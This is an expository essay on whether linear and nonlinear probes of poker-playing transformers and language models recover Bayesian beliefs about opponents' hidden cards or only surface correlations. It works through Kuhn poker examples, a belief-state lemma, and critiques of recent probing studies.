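# Do probes of game-playing models find learned beliefs about hidden cards, or surface correlations?

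## Hidden quantities in card games and what a probe can tell us about them

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from a neural network's activations, the vectors of numbers the network computes between input and output. In card games the quantity is usually something a player cannot see, such as an opponent's card or the chance of beating it. A probe that predicts it well may be using an estimate that the network computes internally, or it may be using little more than the visible cards and bets, which carry a good deal of information about the hidden cards. These possibilities are harder to tell apart in poker than in chess, because even a perfect reasoner would be uncertain about a hidden card, so no probe can predict it correctly every time.

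### One hand of Kuhn poker

In an imperfect-information game, players can't see some of the facts that matter to them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of that field, gives the rules of a tiny example, Kuhn poker. The deck contains only a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player either checks, which adds nothing to the pot, or bets one chip. After a check, the second player can also check or can bet. If both check, the higher card takes the pot. A player who faces a bet either calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot.

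Suppose the first player holds the king, the second holds the queen, and the first player checks. The second player can't see the first player's card, so doesn't know whether the queen is higher. Before the check, the second player had reason to think a jack and a king equally likely. Whether they still are depends on the first player's policy, the rule (possibly random) by which a player chooses actions, which game theorists usually call a "strategy". *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (Hopner and Loza Mencía, 2018) defines it as a function that assigns a probability to each legal action in each information set, a set of situations that the player cannot tell apart. Queen against jack and queen against king form one such set here, so the second player has to follow the same rule in both.

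*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a monograph on game theory and reinforcement learning, uses an example in which the first player always checks a jack or a queen and checks a king two-thirds of the time. By Bayes' rule, an onlooker who sees only the check should give the jack, queen and king probabilities of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. The second player holds the queen and can rule it out, which leaves 0.6 for the jack and 0.4 for the king. These probabilities form the second player's belief state, which is the probability distribution over the hidden facts given everything observed so far. A posterior is the belief state that Bayes' rule gives for a stated prior and stated policies. According to the monograph, the posterior is undefined without the policies.

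In poker, a range is a probability distribution over the hands a player may hold. In Texas hold'em, where each player has two private cards and everyone shares up to five public ones, a range is a list of 1,326 probabilities, one for each possible two-card hand. The poker program in *DeepStack* (2017) keeps its own range as a vector of these probabilities and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action it takes.

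### The card, the posterior and the equity

The possible targets for a probe are easy to confuse. One is the opponent's actual card, which in the example is a king. A player can't deduce that card from holding a queen and seeing a check. Another is the posterior, the probabilities that the evidence supports, which here are 0.6 for a jack and 0.4 for a king. The posterior is correct even though it favours the jack and the opponent holds the king.

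The remaining target is hand equity, the share of the pot a hand would win on average if the dealer turned over all the remaining cards with no more betting. A poker-playing program printed in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) computes it as

equity = (weighted wins + ½ × weighted ties) / total weight

where each possible opponent hand counts with its probability as the weight. Everything hangs on those weights. If the opponent's card is random, the queen beats one of the two possible cards and its equity is 0.5. Against the range that the check implies, it is 0.6.

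The table varies only how often the first player checks with a king. The cards and the check stay the same, and the first player always checks with a jack.

| First player checks a king | Posterior for jack and king | Queen's equity against a random card | Queen's equity against the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| two times in three | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| never | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

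Equity against random hands depends only on the cards a player can see, so betting doesn't change it. The "hand strength" that Hopner and Loza Mencía describe for hold'em is of this type. On the last betting round, it is the probability of winning against a uniformly random opponent hand. On earlier rounds, it is that probability averaged over the cards still to come. Once all five public cards are out, it can be computed by comparing the player's hand with the 990 possible opponent hands.

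Calculating equity against an opponent's likely hands requires first inferring which hands are likely. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) describes a program that applied Bayes' rule to its precomputed strategies to get the distributions over hands, then computed each hand's equity. Equity against random hands doesn't require that inference, so a probe that recovers it may show that a network combines visible cards well, but it isn't evidence that the network has inferred anything from an opponent's behaviour.

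### From game records to a probe's score

The networks are mostly transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and they receive poker games as text. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, used a notation in which "p3 f" means that player three folds and "p3 cbr" followed by an amount means that player three bets or raises. Software splits each record into tokens, the units that a language model takes in and puts out. In next-token training, the network receives the start of a record, and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next. Kamel and colleagues used a variant in which they blanked out some tokens and scored the network only on filling the gaps. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, instead gave general-purpose language models the rules and the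 betting history in the prompt. Their version of Kuhn poker has three players, twenty cards and up to three betting rounds.

At each layer and each token, a transformer carries a vector known as the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. These are the activations that matter most here. In the network of Kamel and colleagues the vector has 768 entries. To build a probe, researchers run many hands through the network, store the vector *h* from a chosen layer and token, pair it with the known value of the target *z*, and train a small model to predict *z* from *h*. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout. A linear probe, in the form that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives, is

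ẑ = g(Wh + b)

where the matrix W and the vector b are what the probe learns. The function g fits the output to the target. For equity it can simply pass the number through. For a distribution over cards it is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The nonlinear probe of Kamel and colleagues has one hidden layer:

ẑ = g(W₁ ReLU(W₂h))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe respond to combinations that a weighted sum cannot express, such as one entry being high while another is low.

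The label in the training data is often the actual card, but a probe trained on these labels learns to estimate a posterior if training goes well. Sobotka and colleagues train their card probe with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the true card. The average loss is lowest when the probe's probabilities match how often each card occurs among hands with the same activations. Sobotka and colleagues call such an estimate an "internal belief", and they state that the term does not presuppose that the model uses the estimate.

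The right score for a probe depends on its target. Accuracy is the share of hands in which the probe's top guess is the true card, and it means little without a baseline and the best achievable score for comparison. In the twenty-card game, a player who knows only their own card guesses a given opponent's card correctly one time in nineteen, which gives a baseline. After the check in the Kuhn hand, the best available guess is "jack", which is right 60 per cent of the time, so 60 per cent is the best accuracy to expect there.

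For whole distributions the usual measure is total variation distance,

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p − q|

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The posterior (0.6, 0.4) lies only 0.1 from an even split. It lies 0.6 from the truth, since the actual king corresponds to (0, 1). A flawless Bayesian estimate can look poor if researchers score it against the card.

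Because equity is a single number, the studies evaluate probes for it with correlation and R squared. Pearson's correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predictions and true values follow a straight line. Any upward-sloping line counts, so a probe that always estimates half the true equity gets a perfect 1. R squared is stricter and would give that probe a score below 1.

R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

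Here z̄ is the average true value. A probe scores 0 if it guesses that average for every hand and 1 if its predictions are exact. Getting the scale wrong lowers the score, which can fall below zero.

### Four ways for a probe to succeed

*Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method by Belinkov (2021), points out that a probe's score depends on the probe and the probing data as well as on the network and the data it was trained on. The network computes its activations from the visible record, so they cannot contain more information about a hidden card than the record does. Even a good score on hands outside the probe's training data doesn't show whether the network or the probe turned that record into an estimate, or whether the estimate affects the network's play.

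A probe may succeed because the activations hold a surface feature that is correlated with the hidden quantity, such as the size of the last bet. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes this problem in general terms, noting that a probe for *z* may pick up a correlated feature, *z\**, instead. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), probes scored above 50 per cent on representations that did not contain the concept, as long as a correlated feature was present. Their accuracy rose with the strength of the correlation. If the same thing happens in poker, a surface baseline (a predictor of the same quantity trained on the visible cards and actions instead of on activations) should do about as well as the probe. The probe should also make errors when the usual correlation fails, for instance when an opponent bets big with a weak hand.

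A probe may compute the hidden quantity itself rather than read it from the model. The clearest discussion of this concerns a transformer trained only on lists of moves from Othello, a board game with nothing hidden. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* recounts that linear probes at first failed to recover the board from the activations, while nonlinear ones reached about 98 per cent. But the activations might have been only a compressed copy of the moves, from which a strong enough probe could work out the board. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds a cruder possibility, that a nonlinear probe memorises its training set. If the probe is doing the work, its score should depend heavily on its power and on how much data it gets, and an equally powerful predictor given the raw record of play should match it.

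Linear probes of the Othello model reached 99.5 per cent accuracy once researchers labelled the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", so the earlier failure came from the choice of labels. In poker, a linear probe could also mislead by succeeding when the model has only stored the betting. Bayes' rule multiplies together one probability for each action, which becomes addition on a logarithmic scale. If the chance of each action depends only on the opponent's card, then a weighted sum of the stored actions, followed by a softmax, gives the posterior. A linear probe could do this calculation itself, so even a simple probe's success does not guarantee that the model had computed the posterior.

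A network may also compute the estimate without using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses. Belinkov reports an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training sets where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. They found that probes could still learn to predict the property. An unused estimate of a range would do very well on most tests, since it would agree with the exact posterior, beat the surface baseline and hold up on unfamiliar hands. Researchers would discover that it was unused only if they edited the activations to change the estimate and saw that the network's output stayed the same.

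If the network computes the estimate and uses it, such an edit should change the output in a way that makes sense in poker. For example, a model that chooses its own actions should usually fold more often if the estimate is shifted towards a stronger opposing hand. For a network trained on game records, the edit should change its predictions of what the other players do next and which cards they show at the end.

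A real network can fit more than one of these descriptions, because enough surface regularities together can amount to a computation. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* also covers later work on the Othello network, which found that the network's board representation seems to come from a large number of local rules. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". Some of these rules fail in particular positions and some contradict one another, but together they almost always give the right board.

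### What "spurious" can mean for a hidden card

How well a probe performs does not show whether the correlation it has found is spurious. Bell and Wang (2024) explain in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that, in statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal and arises by chance or from a third variable. Their example is the link between the tides and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the phase of the moon, and changing the tide would not change the light. But the relation is stable, so one could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness.

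A poker posterior fails that standard because it is a statistical association. A bet does not cause the card behind it, so forcing the first player to bet would not give that player a king. The second player's queen does not cause the opponent's card either, and is informative only because both cards came from the same deck. Even a perfect Bayesian player could therefore fairly be described as having only found a correlation.

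Bell and Wang find that machine-learning researchers mostly judge correlations by other standards: whether they are relevant to the task, generalise to unseen data, would be used by a human, or do harm. Generalisation is the standard that fits here, but it must be defined more precisely, because new hands from the same source may repeat the same accidental patterns. If the player in seat three always bluffs a lot in the training records, a raise from that seat is weaker evidence of a strong hand, and an ideal reasoner with only those records would take the seat into account. The same association would mislead in games where the bluffer sits in seat one, so whether relying on the seat is a shortcut depends on which games the model is tested on.

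The more useful question is whether the estimate still follows the right rule when cards, actions or opponents are combined in new ways. The Kuhn hand has known answers to check against. Under the policy with the two-in-three check, if the second player holds the king instead of the queen, a check means the first player is equally likely to have the jack or the queen. If the second player holds the queen and the first player bets, the first player must have the king. If the first player is instead an opponent who never checks a king, a check when the second player holds the queen means the first player must have the jack. An estimate that always gives the jack a 60 per cent chance after a check is right for the original hand, but wrong once the second player's card or the opponent's policy changes.

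Changing the opponent is a fair test only if the network can detect the change from its input. When a record holds a single hand by an anonymous player, the correct posterior averages over all the policies in the training population, so the estimate should stay the same whoever the opponent is. An unchanged estimate counts as a failure only if the experimenter has supplied earlier hands by the same opponent or a description of how that opponent plays.

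## Theory: what an ideal predictor would have to represent

A network trained on poker records must predict many tokens that depend on cards missing from its input. The best possible prediction weights each possibility for the missing cards by its posterior probability, which is the main theoretical reason to expect beliefs inside a network that predicts well. But a network can predict perfectly without representing those probabilities where a researcher looks for them.

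Kuhn poker is again the example, now with a first player who bets a jack one time in three, always checks a queen and always bets a king. This is one of a family of optimal first-player policies that Kuhn found in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*. In all of them, the first player never opens by betting a queen, and bets a jack exactly one-third as often as a king. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) lists the same ratio. The first player can bet a king with any frequency from never to always, and here always does. Each of these policies, paired with Kuhn's solution for the second player, forms a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by deviating alone.

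### From the next token to the hidden card

Write h for the history (everything in the record so far), x for the next token and z for the hidden facts. Then

p(x | h) = Σ_z p(x, z | h) = Σ_z p(x | z, h) p(z | h)

The first step sums the joint probability of x and z over every possible z. The second step splits each joint probability into the probability of z and the probability of x given z. The factor p(z | h) is the belief state, and Kamel and colleagues start from this formula to argue that a poker model should learn one.

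Suppose the second player holds the king, the first player checks and the second player bets. The first player checks a jack two times in three and a queen every time, so the posterior is 2/5 for the jack and 3/5 for the queen. In Kuhn's solution the first player now folds every jack and calls with a queen two times in three. The chance that the next token is a call is

2/5 × 0 + 3/5 × 2/3 = 2/5

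A predictor that ignored the check would assign equal probability to the jack and the queen and put the chance of a call at 1/3. This would slightly raise its training loss on hands like this one.

The link is even closer at a showdown. If the second player calls a bet, the next token in the record is the first player's card, and the best prediction of that token is the posterior over that card.

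At other tokens, the ideal prediction doesn't depend on the belief about the hidden card. For example, right after the first player bets, the next token is the second player's reply. If the record includes the second player's card, the reply depends only on that card and the bet, so p(x | z, h) is the same for every z. The posterior probabilities, which sum to 1, then disappear from the formula. A perfect predictor of the next token doesn't need to consider the first player's card here, although a person following the hand would be thinking hard about it. If the second player folds, the first player's card never appears, and nothing later in the hand depends on it.

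### The linearity lemma

Kamel and colleagues extend the formula from the next token to any future event. They treat poker as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which a hidden state S changes step by step and a player sees only part of it. Let b(s) be the probability of state s given the history H, and let F be an event such as "the first player calls" or "the first player wins the pot". Their lemma is that, for fixed policies,

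Pr(F | H) = Σ_s b(s) v_F(s)

where v_F(s) is the chance of F starting from state s. The proof takes three steps.

1. Exactly one state is the true one, so Pr(F | H) is the sum over s of Pr(F and S = s | H).
2. Each term in that sum equals Pr(S = s | H) times Pr(F | S = s, H), and the first of these factors is b(s).
3. If the future depends on the past only through the current state (the Markov property), H makes no difference to Pr(F | S = s, H). It is then a fixed number for each s, and that number is v_F(s).

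"Linear" means that the weights v_F(s) stay the same whatever the history was. Only the belief changes from hand to hand.

Equity is also a weighted sum of the probabilities in a belief. For a player holding a queen, the weight is 1 if the opponent holds a jack and 0 if the opponent holds a king. In hold'em, a player who sees only their own two cards faces 1,225 possible hands for each opponent, and equity reduces the probabilities of all of them to one number. Many different ranges give the same equity, so recovering equity with a probe tests only that sum.

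The Markov property in step 3 requires the state to include more than the hidden cards. Suppose the second player holds the jack and the first player checks, so the first player must have the queen. If the second player also checks, the hand ends, but if the second player bets, the first player calls two times in three. The second player is certain about the queen in both cases, but a call is possible only after the bet. The state therefore has to include the betting so far, and Kamel and colleagues define it as the full specification of the game.

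Each simulated player in the training data gets randomly chosen settings for things like bluff frequency and willingness to call. These settings affect later actions, so z has to include them as well as the cards, and the belief in the lemma is then a joint distribution over cards and playing styles. A researcher who takes z to be the cards alone can still use the mixture formula, because it keeps h inside p(x | z, h), but the weights then vary with h instead of being fixed as in the lemma.

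Such a belief would have to cover more than a thousand trillion combinations of five opponents' hands, even before accounting for their playing styles, but the residual stream of Kamel and colleagues' network has only 768 entries. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) expect that a transformer could hold a belief only in compressed form in realistic settings such as board games. Theory doesn't yet predict which parts of the belief the compressed form would keep.

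### What the lemma leaves open

The lemma relates probabilities to beliefs, with no premise about how a network stores information. Kamel and colleagues write that a model predicting the next token "must carry information at least as strong as" the belief. A network can meet that requirement by keeping a copy of the record, because the posterior is a function of the record.

Even the copy doesn't have to be present at every token. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves this with a data set of two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. The letter after the opening A or B is always C, so a network can predict it perfectly from the same vector in both cases. That vector, computed at the opening letter, then contains nothing about which letter it was. Predicting the last letter requires the opening one, which the network can retrieve through attention, the mechanism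 that lets a transformer draw on any earlier token. In Kuhn poker, the token after the first player's bet has the same structure, because the posterior is irrelevant to the next token and becomes relevant a step later.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, blame these lookups, which remove any pressure to summarise the past at each step. They add a training task in which the network predicts its own next activation vector from the current vector and the next token. They prove that if a network does both this and next-token prediction perfectly, its final layer must hold enough information at every token to predict the rest of the sequence. This is because one can draw a token from the vector, compute the next vector from the two, and repeat until the sequence ends. They call any such vector a belief state, which is a broader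 use of the term than a probability distribution over hidden facts, since a verbatim copy of the history would also qualify.

Shai and colleagues, however, point out that a distinction that doesn't affect the next token may affect a later one, so a network that discards it will eventually predict worse. For a recurrent network, which passes a single state from one token to the next, an older theorem shows that an optimal predictor's state must contain everything about the past that helps to predict the future. They call the implication for transformers "much less obvious". They hypothesize that a transformer must also hold this information at each token, though perhaps spread over several layers, and the belief geometry they found in small trained transformers fits this hypothesis. The counterexample of Hu and colleagues doesn't quite contradict the hypothesis, since it concerns only the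 vector from which the network computes its prediction, and the current letter is always available at the input layer. But the counterexample does mean that a probe's failure at one layer and one token is poor evidence that a network lacks a belief.

Good prediction also doesn't require a belief to be linear in the activations. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that perfectly predicts a process producing two random bits and then a third bit computed from them, but has no linear representation of the belief. So it is an empirical finding, as they say, that trained networks do have one.

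The word "linear" also has two incompatible meanings here, linear in log-odds and linear in probability. Kamel and colleagues illustrate their lemma with a coin that is one of two types, each with its own chance of heads. Each toss adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio to a running total, the log-odds of one type against the other. They assume that the network stores this total along one direction in its activations, so a linear probe can read it. But the lemma is about probabilities, and a probability is an S-shaped function of the log-odds. For example, log-odds of 0, log 3 and 2 log 3 are evenly spaced, but the corresponding probabilities are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. If a network stores log-odds linearly, a probe for probabilities can be exact if it ends in a softmax, but a purely linear one will have some error.

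### The best score a probe can get

Suppose the second player holds the queen and faces a bet. Before the bet, the first player had a 1/2 chance of holding the jack and a 1/2 chance of holding the king. The first player bets the jack one time in three and the king always, so the jack has weight 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 and the king has weight 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. Dividing each weight by their total gives probabilities of 1/4 for the jack and 3/4 for the king. The queen beats only the jack, so its equity has fallen from 1/2 to 1/4.

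These figures hold at every equilibrium in which the first player ever bets a king, because they depend only on the one-to-three ratio. The ratio is one to three because calling costs one chip and makes a pot of four, so with equity of exactly 1/4 the second player neither gains nor loses by calling. If the first player bluffed more often or less often than this, the second player would have a clear best reply.

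The same calculation for every card and action gives this table.

| Second player's card | First player's action | Posterior for the first player's card | Share of all hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | bet | king 1 | 3/18 |
| Jack | check | queen 1 | 3/18 |
| Queen | bet | king 3/4, jack 1/4 | 4/18 |
| Queen | check | jack 1 | 2/18 |
| King | bet | jack 1 | 1/18 |
| King | check | queen 3/5, jack 2/5 | 5/18 |

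Someone who knows only the second player's card guesses the first player's card correctly half the time. Someone who sees only the action does best by guessing "king" after a bet and "queen" after a check, and is right 2/3 of the time. With both the card and the action, the best guesses are right in 15 hands out of 18, or 5/6. No probe can beat that on average if the activations come from a record that stops at the first player's action. A clearly higher score on a large test set would mean information had leaked into the record, such as a card shown later in the hand.

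A probe with 67 per cent accuracy, the intermediate figure, would be well above the 50 per cent possible from the second player's own card alone, but it might be reading only the last token.

A simple rule that contains no probabilities can reach the accuracy ceiling of 5/6. It predicts a king after a bet and a queen after a check, unless the second player holds that card, in which case it predicts the jack. Accuracy depends only on which card gets the highest probability, so a probe that gave the king 0.55 or 0.95 after a bet would score the same as one that gave it the correct 0.75.

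Log loss, the cross-entropy measure used to train card probes, does register the difference. Solinas, Haluška and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Bayesian Filtering*, prove that the average loss of a program that tracks beliefs splits into three parts. Their proof carries over to probes if the network's activations take the place of the program's own summary of what it has observed:

loss = uncertainty left by the record + information lost in the activations + error of the probe

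In the Kuhn game, the record leaves 0.45 bits of uncertainty per hand, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows only the second player's card. A probe that reaches 0.45 bits has recovered the exact posterior. This means the activations kept all the relevant information, but so would activations that merely store the tokens.

The best possible accuracy depends on the policy as well as the game. If the first player bets a king with probability γ and a jack with probability γ/3, the best possible accuracy is 1/2 + γ/3, which ranges from 50 to 83 per cent across Kuhn's family of equally good policies. Researchers therefore have to calculate it for the players who generated the data.

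### How stored tokens can pass for a belief

A linear probe can work out a posterior from stored actions because Bayes' rule becomes a sum on a logarithmic scale. Taking logarithms of the formula in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025), a paper on games in which one player knows something the other doesn't, gives that sum in full:

log p(z | h) = log p(z) + log σ(a₁ | z) + log σ(a₂ | z, a₁) + … − constant

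Here σ is the informed player's policy and a₁, a₂, … are that player's actions. The formula doesn't include the other player's policy, although σ may depend on the other player's public actions. The constant makes the probabilities sum to 1, and a softmax does this normalization automatically.

In the Kuhn game this sum is short enough to write out. Each visible fact has a score for each card the first player might hold. For each card, we add the scores of the facts that are true, then apply a softmax to the totals. A score of −20 stands in for the logarithm of zero.

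| Visible fact | Score for jack | Score for queen | Score for king |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second player holds the jack | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Second player holds the queen | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Second player holds the king | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| First player bets | log 1/3 | −20 | 0 |
| First player checks | log 2/3 | 0 | −20 |

When the player holds a queen and faces a bet, the totals are log 1/3 for the jack, −40 for the queen and 0 for the king. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 1/4, almost exactly 0, and 3/4. The same calculation also reproduces the other five rows of the earlier table.

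This calculator is a linear probe with five binary inputs that record which tokens occurred (a one-hot encoding). If a network's activations preserve those inputs in any linearly readable form, a linear probe can learn the scores from its own training data and output the exact posterior, with 5/6 accuracy and a loss of 0.45 bits. This is possible even if the network never combined the card with the action, so the natural surface baseline is the same linear model trained directly on the tokens.

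Adding up fixed scores works in the three-card game because each token always counts as the same evidence. In hold'em, what a token is evidence for often depends on the board. A large bet when three hearts are on the table makes a heart flush more likely, while the same bet on a different board is evidence for other hands. A fixed score for "large bet" cannot express this, so a linear probe would need activations in which the network had already combined the bet with the board. A probe that tracked such combinations would be better evidence of computation inside the network than anything in the three-card game. A sum of fixed scores may still approximate many hold'em posteriors quite well, but theory alone doesn't settle how well.

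### Beliefs depend on the opponent's policy

A posterior over the hidden cards is defined only when the players' policies are specified. *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) assumes that the players' joint policy is fixed and known to everyone.

In most poker data, the opponent's policy is unknown. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, note that once an opponent's policy is fixed, poker becomes a single-player problem whose probabilities are specific to that opponent. Their program reads earlier hands against the same player, and in small poker games against weak opponents it won roughly twice as much per hand as it did when those hands were hidden. Earlier hands evidently contain usable information about a policy, but we can't tell from the higher winnings whether the program turned that information into a belief about cards.

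Uncertainty about the policy also means we can't simply add the scores. Suppose half of all first players never bet a jack and the other half bet it one time in three. Both types always check a queen and bet a king half the time. On average, the population bets a jack one time in six and a king half the time, which is one of Kuhn's equilibrium policies. The second player holds the queen.

| What earlier hands revealed | Probability of a king after a bet | Probability of a king after a check |
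|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| this player once bet a jack | 3/5 | 3/7 |

The earlier bluff makes a king less likely after a bet and more likely after a check. A fixed score for "this player has bluffed before" can only shift the estimate in one direction, so no table of scores like the one above can reproduce all four numbers. If a linear probe recovered them from a network's activations, the network must have at least partly combined the earlier bluff with the current action. This is about the smallest example in which a linear probe can distinguish a computed belief from stored tokens.

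A learned belief can also go out of date when policies change. Solinas and colleagues observe that a network which maps the old belief and the latest observation directly to a new belief is not given the policy, so it builds in the policies from its training. Their method avoids this by taking the policy as an input. At each step, it draws possible hidden states from the current belief, moves them forward under the given policy, and weights them by how well they explain the new observation. A model trained on plain poker records does not receive the policy as an input.

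Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, address the same problem in programs that keep improving their strategy during a game. Their belief model is a transformer that receives what a player knows and generates sequences of actions and chance events that could have led to that situation. The probabilities of those sequences change with the strategy, so the researchers keep training the belief model alongside it. They warn that otherwise the program would optimise its play against an outdated distribution, which they call a "belief-strategy mismatch".

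A coin game shows how a wrong belief can make a player lose. Player 2 secretly picks heads or tails, and Player 1 tries to match it, earning twice as much for matching tails as for matching heads. Player 1 should pick heads if the probability that Player 2 picked heads is above 2/3, and tails if it is below. In equilibrium that probability is exactly 2/3, so both choices look equally good to Player 1. If Player 1 always assumes 2/3, it has no reason not to play tails every time, and Player 2 can then beat it by switching to heads.

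For this reason, one method that Kubicek and colleagues use makes no fixed assumption about how the opponent has played. It weights hidden states only by chance and the player's own policy, and lets a hypothetical opponent choose whether to continue from each position or take a set payoff. The resulting distribution differs from the Bayesian posterior by design. If a network learned to play with a method like this, a probe might find that distribution in its activations, and a researcher who compared it with the posterior would wrongly record an error.

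## Decoding studies in poker: what was found and what was left open

Kamel and colleagues trained a small transformer on simulated poker records and probed it for the strength of a player's hand. Sobotka and colleagues gave poker prompts to large general-purpose language models and probed them for an opponent's card. Both teams' probes beat guessing, but neither result shows that a network inferred hidden cards from the betting.

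### A transformer trained on simulated hold'em

Kamel and colleagues could not find enough complete poker records, so they wrote a simulator and generated over two million hands of six-player no-limit hold'em, in which a player can bet anything up to all their chips. Each hand starts with fresh stacks and a randomly chosen style for each player. A style has seven settings: readiness to raise, how strictly the player follows its equity, bluff frequency, willingness to call, the size of first bets, the size of raises, and how often the player keeps betting in later rounds. On each turn, the simulator estimates the player's equity by simulation and applies rules of thumb that depend on the style. The players never adapt to each other.

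The network has 87 million parameters and the same architecture as the smallest GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Training took 13 passes through the data, or about seven hours on one graphics processor. The network learned to fill gaps in the records. Software created these gaps by replacing some tokens in each record with a gap marker and moving each missing token to a later position, after an answer marker. The network could therefore read some of what followed a gap before filling it.

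This training task weakens the theoretical case for a belief state. The mixture formula applies to a network trained to predict every next token, but this network was penalized only on the answers, so training didn't directly reward keeping a belief up to date throughout the betting. If a missing token is an opponent's private card, though, the ideal answer is the posterior over that card, so the network's output would show its belief without a probe. The paper doesn't report how well the network filled such gaps.

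The training records probably listed everyone's cards, since the researchers had to mask the other five players' cards for the equity experiment. Training is less likely to teach a network to infer opponents' cards if it can usually read them in the records.

### Hand rank is visible

The first target was hand rank, the category that a player's private cards form with the public ones, such as a pair or three of a kind. Straights and flushes were too rare to probe for, and the probes typically had four classes. Weak hands were far more common than strong ones, so Kamel and colleagues capped the number of examples in each class at the 40th percentile of the class sizes. With four classes, this makes the two largest equal but leaves the smallest unchanged. Always guessing one of the two largest classes could therefore be right more than a quarter of the time, though less than half.

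On hands that neither the network nor the probes had seen in training, the linear probe was right about 80 per cent of the time and the nonlinear probe about 98 per cent. Kamel and colleagues conclude that the network represents the state of a hand "rather than just memorizing statistics". But a player's current hand rank follows from cards printed in the record, so this result can't be evidence of a belief about anything hidden.

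The linear probe's 80 per cent could still be evidence that the network does some of the card matching, because a weighted sum over a list of cards can't reliably detect a pair. For example, the pairs K♠K♥ and Q♠Q♥ contain the same four cards as the non-pairs K♠Q♠ and K♥Q♥, so the two pairs' scores have the same total as the two non-pairs' scores, and both pairs can't score higher than both non-pairs. Part of the 80 per cent may come from simpler cues, such as the number of public cards, because only a high card or a pair is possible before any appear. The nonlinear probe may itself have done the matching that added the remaining 18 points.

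Kamel and colleagues also blanked out an action, such as a fold, and probed for it. Both kinds of probe were right about 80 per cent of the time. The network was trained to fill gaps, so this result mostly confirms that the training worked.

### What a correlation of 0.59 could mean

The equity result is closer to a test of belief. The researchers masked all private cards except player one's and trained a nonlinear probe on equity labels from simulations. On test hands, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the labels, averaged over repeated runs. Even after the best possible rescaling, they account for only about 35 per cent of the variation in equity (0.59² ≈ 0.35).

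How good this is depends on which hands the simulations dealt to the opponents, and the paper doesn't specify them. For the method, it cites a 1999 paper by Billings and colleagues on selective sampling, in which a program favours opposing hands that fit what it has learned about the opponents. But the description of the data generator never mentions weighting hands by the betting.

| Opposing hands in the simulation | What a reader needs to estimate the label | Best possible correlation |
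|---|---|---|
| random | player one's cards, the public cards and the number of opponents | close to 1 |
| weighted to fit the betting | the same, plus an inference from the betting | close to 1 |
| the hands actually dealt | the same, plus an inference from the betting | below 1, because the hands stay uncertain |

The labels seem most likely to have used random hands, because the generator is so simple. In that case the probe's score is unimpressive, since everything needed to predict the labels is visible, and even a perfect score would not show any inference about opponents. If the labels used the hands actually dealt, 0.59 could be close to the best possible score.

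Even if the labels take the betting into account, a probe can correlate highly with them while ignoring the betting. The previous section's Kuhn game, in which the first player always bets a king, is an example. The second player's equity against a random card is 0 with a jack, 1/2 with a queen and 1 with a king. Across all hands, these values have a correlation of 0.89 with the exact equity against the first player's range. Only the small remainder depends on the inference from betting that the probe is supposed to detect.

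Betting can also help a probe without any inference about opponents. The simulated players act on their own equity, so player one's bets and folds are noisy evidence of that equity. A probe could beat chance just by learning that a player who has raised usually has a good hand.

The choice of probe doesn't fit the theory well either. Equity is a weighted sum of the probabilities in a belief, so a linear probe should recover it if the network stores its belief linearly. However, the paper reports an equity result only for the nonlinear probe. If the network stores log-odds instead, a linear probe would lose some accuracy, and the size of that loss would have been informative.

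An appendix describes a research programme of linear probes for ranges and edits to the activations, but the paper reports no results from either. It also has no surface baseline or untrained network for comparison. It does not probe for opponents' cards or ranges, the targets that would require a belief about hidden cards.

### Early layers and triangles

Equity and hand rank were both easiest to decode in the early layers. For equity, R squared was highest from "layer 0" to about layer 4 and then declined. The paper doesn't define layer 0, which in some software means the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the network) and in other software means the output of the first layer. An embedding represents only one token and its position, so no probe could read a hand rank from it with 98 per cent accuracy. Layer 0 must therefore be the output of the first layer, unless the researchers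 pooled vectors from many tokens.

By that point, attention has had one chance to combine information from earlier tokens. One step is enough to collect the visible cards, and may also be enough for a crude inference that adds a fixed score for each bet, like the table of scores for Kuhn poker. The early peak therefore fits card lookup at least as well as a belief.

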